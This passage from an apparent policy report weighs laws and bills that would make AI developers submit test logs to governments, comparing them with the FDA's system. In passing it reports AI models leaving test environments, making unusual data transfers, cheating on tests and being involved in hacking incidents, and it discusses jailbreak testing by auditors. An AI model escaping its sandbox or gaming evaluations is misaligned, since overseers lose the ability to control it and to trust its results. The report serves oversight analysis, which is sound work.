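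The total number of transcripts is a poor denominator for judging how risky the faulty tests were, because most of those 481 million transcripts had no connection with the tests. If a model ran one faulty scenario 400 times and left the test environment in 4 runs, the rate for that scenario would be 1%, however many other transcripts the developer kept. To calculate these rates, an analyst needs the number of runs for each scenario and each model.

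UK AISI caught its own incident much faster. It started the test on July 25, noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. Because the institute was testing two developers' models and kept the records for both, it could also see immediately that both were involved. It identified 19 events, 2 with an OpenAI model and 17 with another developer's. These counts do not show which model was more likely to break the rules, because the rates would be about the same if the institute ran the other developer's model eight or nine times as often.

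### Whether developers would record less

A developer that has to hand over every internal result might produce fewer of them. It could delete logs sooner, discuss problems by phone instead of in writing, or avoid searches that might turn up something embarrassing. The government would then have access to all the records, but they would contain less information, and the developer might also find fewer of its own mistakes.

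The 2026 incidents provide some evidence against this. Anthropic found the January incident while assembling material to share with METR, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident Months After It Happened* (2026). This preparation led the company to notice transcripts that its own review had missed. Anthropic then agreed to let METR study transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who could share confidential information. The investigation was initially set to last eight weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

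But Anthropic chose METR and agreed to the terms. A company that feared the results of an investigation might behave quite differently if a law forced it to open its files, so Anthropic's experience is weak evidence of how such a company would act.

Developers also keep detailed logs for their own use, to find out why a model failed and how to improve it. OpenAI could not have traced the cheating back to training without them. The objection is therefore stronger for candid notes, extra searches and tests prompted by curiosity than for logs that software saves automatically.

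Unlike drug companies, AI developers do not need good records to get approval, so a law requiring them to submit records would probably also have to require them to keep those records. It could specify which logs developers must save and for how long, and require a count of all versions and test runs. Inspectors could then ask about any unexplained gap in the counts.

Such a rule would still not make developers run tests they would rather avoid. An institute with access to the model could run some of those tests itself. Confidentiality might also help, because developers may be more willing to record a failure if reporting it to the government does not automatically make it public. The companies in METR's four-developer study, for example, told METR about incidents privately and kept control over what it published.

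## Making submission compulsory: what the laws and bills would collect

Developers of the most capable AI models already have some legal duties to report on them, in the European Union and in a few American states. Legislators have proposed many more. Someone who wants to pool evidence across developers would ask five questions about each scheme:

- Is it compulsory?
- Does it reach record-level results, such as the log of every test run?
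- Does it set a common format?
- Does it cover training information and internal evaluations?
- Does one government body see every developer?

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315. The other schemes in the table are proposals, so their answers describe what they would do if they became law.

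| Scheme | Compulsory? | Record-level results? | Common format? | Training information and internal evaluations? | One body sees every developer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Yes, but the Code is voluntary | A few samples, more on request | Only for summaries of training data | Both | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | No | Summaries of some internal assessments | Yes, for large developers, but in little detail |
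| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Yes | No | No | Much as in California | One body in each state |
| American AI Security Act | Yes | From the government's own tests | Left to later regulations | Both | Yes |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | Probably, on request | Only for the government's own tests | Both, including raw training data | Yes |
| Senate draft | Yes | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
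| Great American AI Act draft | Yes | For auditors only | Voluntary standards | For auditors only | Only for published reports and incidents |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Yes | For outside evaluators, if at all | No | Public reports, with more for evaluators | Only for reports and incidents |
| California's recommendations | Yes | Auditors' full findings, perhaps without the records | State standards, but auditors design the tests | Through auditors | Yes |

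Nothing in the table would give a government every developer's test runs in one format, which is roughly what the FDA gets for patients.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU comes closest. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Under *Article 91*, as published by the Commission, the office can demand the documents the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The Commission sets a deadline and can fine the developer for an incomplete or misleading answer.

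The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test models when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The Office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through the kind of connection customers' software uses, or by deeper means, including source code. The detailed rules for these tests entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS noted that the draft rules also listed model weights and the computers that host the model.

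The Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million.

Article 91 limits pooling because it ties each request to one developer's compliance. An analyst who wanted to know why five models share a fault would have to present that as a compliance question or go through the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office and can ask the Commission to obtain information they need for their work. Article 92 leaves more room for pooling, because the AI Office could investigate a systemic risk by running the same tests on several developers' models and keeping the log of every run. But it does not set up routine tests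 for every new model.

The Commission's reach also depends on models entering the European market. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5.1 only to certain US organizations, so the model may never have come within that reach.

### Five samples from each test

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a Code of Practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as voluntary. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta did not sign, and Christoph notes that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information.

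The EU's main route to internal evaluations is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Under its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a developer gives the AI Office a report on each of its most capable models by the time it releases the model. The report contains all evaluation results relevant to systemic risks and explains how the developer ran and scored the tests and elicited the model's abilities. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

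Five sample runs are enough to see what a test looked like, but not to measure how often something went wrong. If a model cheats in 10% of its runs, five random runs have a 41% chance of including an example. If it cheats in 1% of them, the chance is about 5%, and the AI Office would need to request about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one example.

The Code specifies which subjects developers should cover but lets them choose their own tests, so two developers could both follow it closely and submit biology results that nobody can compare.

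The Code also expects developers to bring in independent outside evaluators. A developer may skip this if its model is at least as safe as one that already complies, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. Developers must give evaluators "appropriate" access, which Charnock and colleagues note can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". Two developers could therefore give very different access and both claim to have met the standard.

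The EU requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data using the AI Office's template. The summary must list the large public datasets the developer used, the websites that supplied the most material, and the AI models it used to generate training data. An analyst could compare these lists to see whether models with the same fault shared a source. The summaries would be less useful if the fault came from how developers reward their models during training.

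Many developers have not filled in the template. In late August, the AI Office sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries and had not taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office sent a second set of requests about security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release.

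### Incident reports without an overall view

Developers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, and OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2026. Even so, on November 6 the Commission sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models had caused them.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology policy, said the Commission had received reports but did not have an overall view, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

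This is the clearest evidence so far of what a reporting duty achieves in AI. The Commission received individual reports and could compel the companies to answer further questions, which a testing institute could not have done. But the reports did not provide an overall count.

Virkkunen said the Commission always begins with requests for information and that investigations can follow. The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If it uses them to run the same tests on every developer's models, it will depend less on what developers report.

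### What the American states collect

California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill set no particular standards for developers' safety plans.

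The law also covers models that a developer uses only internally. Under the California Legislature's text, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. A government could learn from these summaries that several developers are worried about the same risk. It could not calculate a failure rate, because a developer can describe a risk as low without giving the number of tests or failures.

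From 2027, the same office must publish a yearly report that combines the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without identifying the developers. This pools a modest amount of information across companies, but developers have to report only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophe that has occurred, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The testing incidents of 2026 probably fell below that threshold, so the first report may leave out most of what an analyst would want to study.

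SB 53 inspired the New York and Illinois laws, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the California law. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Each additional state law gives another government a similar set of documents about the same few companies. An analyst would learn more from a single body with more detailed evidence.

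### Bills that would give federal agencies direct access

The American AI Security Act would make pre-release reviews like those under executive order 14409 compulsory and extend them beyond cyberattacks to chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on November 10, 2026.

Before releasing a covered model, or putting a substantially modified one into use, a developer would have to let the NSA examine it and provide information about its training, safety tests and release plans. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

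One agency could then run the same tests on every covered model and keep the logs. With the extension, it would have more than 40 weekdays, about twice the minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose. How much it learned from the developers' own tests would depend on regulations that the Commerce Department has yet to write. If the regulations required only written accounts, the NSA could not recalculate the results. Because the duty begins shortly before release, the NSA might never learn of versions that a developer tested and abandoned.

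A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further. According to Biometric Update, developers would have to give the Department of Energy code, training data, model weights and design details on request, and could not release a model without complying. This is far more than the government needs to investigate most shared faults, and developers guard some of it very closely.

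Senate negotiators have been working on another bill. It would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. That choice matters more for pooling records across companies than the power to block a model does, because whoever runs the tests will hold the records.

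The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but it is not yet clear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Supporters of the American AI Security Act will probably have to reintroduce it.

### Auditors between developers and the government

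Other proposals would have private auditors examine developers and report to the government. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Each large developer would hire an independent verification organization, certified by CAISI, to check whether it followed its own safety framework and whether that framework was adequate. Developers would have to give the auditors sufficient access to their materials, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The auditors would audit each developer twice a year, and a developer that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

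Under this arrangement, an auditor may see a developer's test records while the government sees only the auditor's verdict. If five developers hired five different auditors, nobody would have records from more than one company. If all five hired the same auditor, it would have all the records, but it would also depend on the five companies for business. Irregular was in that position when it waited for its customers to announce their incidents.

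Trahan and Obernolte later wrote another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan is now reworking. Her changes would require developers to report more kinds of incidents, disclose how they use AI to build new models, and submit to audits of that use. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1.

Anthropic's draft bill also relies on outside evaluators. They would register with the Commerce Department, review developers regularly and tell the department within 72 hours of finding certain kinds of imminent danger, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Developers would publish reports on new models and report major incidents. A weakness shared by several models might stay in separate evaluators' files if it posed no imminent danger. Anthropic, which would have to follow these rules itself, has privately shared the early draft with members of Congress.

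The Senate draft, the Great American AI Act and Anthropic's draft would each override some state laws. That would mean fewer overlapping reports, but a weak federal law could leave governments with less evidence than the states now collect.

California's November 18 recommendations would give the state government more of what auditors find. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent tests throughout a model's training, development and use. Licensed auditors would give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. State officials might also assign auditors to developers instead of letting developers choose their own. Developers would have 48 hours instead of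 15 days to report critical incidents.

These changes address two of the problems METR described in its study of four developers. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous, a METR employee, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. An auditor assigned by the state would have less reason to worry about whether it would be hired again, and regulators who received full findings could see which developer had the weakest safeguards.

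The recommendations have no legal force. Starting December 7, California's legislators can introduce bills based on them, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January.

### Why compel developers at all?

The usual argument for compulsion is that a developer can leave a voluntary scheme whenever taking part becomes inconvenient. When President Trump signed the June order, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026) called it a step in the right direction but said its purely voluntary nature "lacks real teeth". Gottheimer has since argued that private testers cannot replace government reviews because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

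Which models are missing matters most for pooling, whether a developer has left the scheme or has stayed and quietly withheld a version. In the invented example of 20 models, requiring developers to submit all of them would have corrected the estimate from 18% to 30% without any extra tests.

Compulsion can also help developers that already want to cooperate. A company that delays a release for outside tests falls behind rivals that don't, and a rule for everyone removes most of that disadvantage. This may be one reason Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the June order by proposing mandatory third-party tests. Rules can also burden large companies less than small ones, so large companies' support doesn't prove that a rule is well designed.

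The argument for compulsion is weaker where voluntary access already works. CAISI has agreements with five major developers, and most of the known gaps involve particular models rather than companies that withdrew. A law that required access but allowed only brief tests could leave CAISI worse off if developers then gave only the legal minimum.

### Speed, secrecy and staff

Developers release models often, so even short reviews would overlap. If five developers each released a new model or a substantial update every two months, the agency would have 30 reviews a year. It would have two or three under way at any time if each took 30 days, and about five if each took 60. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could release its model if the agency fell behind, so a staff shortage would leave gaps in the evidence rather than delay releases.

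Few governments have the staff for this. Christoph describes the EU unit in charge of the most capable models as small and says qualified outside evaluators are even scarcer. He cites a report that recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. The Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times its present budget, but Congress could authorize the money without providing it.

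Secrecy is a more serious objection to some demands than to others. A government that stored several developers' model weights and training details would be an attractive target for spies. Logs of past tests are less dangerous to hold, provided the government protects any that show how to get around a safeguard. Confidentiality law may also bar a government from using one company's data to judge another's product, even if it obtained both companies' data lawfully.

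Compulsion could also make developers less candid, and helpful advice is much harder to compel than a file. UK AISI asks developers which elicitation techniques work best on their models, and an engineer may answer with a rough hunch that saves the testers a week. If an incomplete or misleading answer could bring a fine, as it can under Article 91, the company's lawyers would probably want to check the reply first and might cut the hunch.

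A government could reduce this problem by keeping the two kinds of request separate. It could require developers to submit lists of versions and test records, with penalties for leaving anything out, and let them give technical advice informally, without the same risk of a fine. Drug companies do something similar when they discuss trial design with the FDA long before they file an application.

### How well the FDA's system fits AI

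Some proposals would copy more of the FDA's system and require a licence for each model. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined this idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They call the FDA's system "approval regulation". Under it, a company must run certain experiments, and the government bases its licensing decision partly or wholly on the results.

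Carpenter and Ezell conclude that a simple copy would suit frontier AI badly, for four main reasons:

- **The product is hard to define.** A pill has a fixed composition, but a developer may change a model's weights, instructions or tools from week to week. A regulator would have to decide which changes make it a new product.
- **Nobody knows all the possible harms, or how likely they are.** A drug trial can look for strokes because doctors know what a stroke is and roughly how often to expect one.
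- **The harm may spread.** A drug mostly affects the person who takes it, whereas an AI model can harm people who never chose to use it.
- **Several companies may share responsibility.** One may train a model, another may adapt it, and a third may build it into a product.

The Hugging Face attack illustrates the third problem. It happened during an internal test, before any decision about release, so a licence required only at release would not have prevented it.

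Only some of these objections to licensing apply to requiring companies to submit evidence. A government does not need to know every possible harm to collect test records, and a large store of them might help it discover harms it had not expected. But it would still have to define a model version and decide which company must report on it. If one developer counted every small update as a version and another counted only major releases, the government could not compare their totals.

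A law that requires submission without licensing also needs a strong penalty, because the government could not refuse approval as the FDA does. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which a developer with billions in revenue could treat as a minor cost. The EU's maximum fines are a stronger threat, though the Commission has not yet shown how readily it will impose them on AI developers.

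Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation in the future. They argue that governments can learn from other kinds of AI regulation, and that better methods of testing models could overcome some of the difficulties.

### Whether standards should come first

One response is to settle how to measure AI risks before requiring developers to submit much. If developers test different things in different ways, nobody will be able to combine their results, even if a law collects them all. Christoph warns that the EU's system could produce paperwork that meets a legal requirement but provides no safety information anyone can act on.

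California's recommendations show how this could happen even with common standards. Each licensed auditor would turn the state's standards into its own test procedures. If the state required models to resist jailbreaks, one auditor might give its experts 10 hours to find a jailbreak, while another might run 1,000 automated attempts. Each could report that the model it tested had passed, and regulators would not know which model was safer. The state could avoid this by requiring every auditor to include the same small set of tests.

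California has begun to establish common methods. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed, sets up a framework for independent auditors. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes a commission that would publish standards, procedures and criteria for the auditors' assessments. The federal Great American AI Act would have CAISI develop standards, but developers would not have to follow them.

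The FDA, by contrast, compelled companies to submit patient tables for decades before it required the CDISC formats, and it pooled the antidepressant trials in the meantime. A government that waited for perfect standards would lose years of evidence and have less experience to draw on when it wrote the standards. However, the FDA could reorganize old tables because most of the trials had recorded similar information about patients. Reorganizing two developers' logs would not help if the developers had set their models different tasks.

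A standard that specifies which tests to run would also probably become outdated sooner than one that specifies what to record. The FDA gives companies at least 24 months' notice of an entirely new format. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate UK AISI estimated in February 2026, models could complete tasks about 34 times as long by the end of such a notice period, and a test chosen at the start would probably be far too easy. But a rule that every log record the exact model version, the number of attempts, the token limit and how the tester treated cheating would still make sense. A legislature could require those details now and let a testing institute choose new tasks as often as it needed to.
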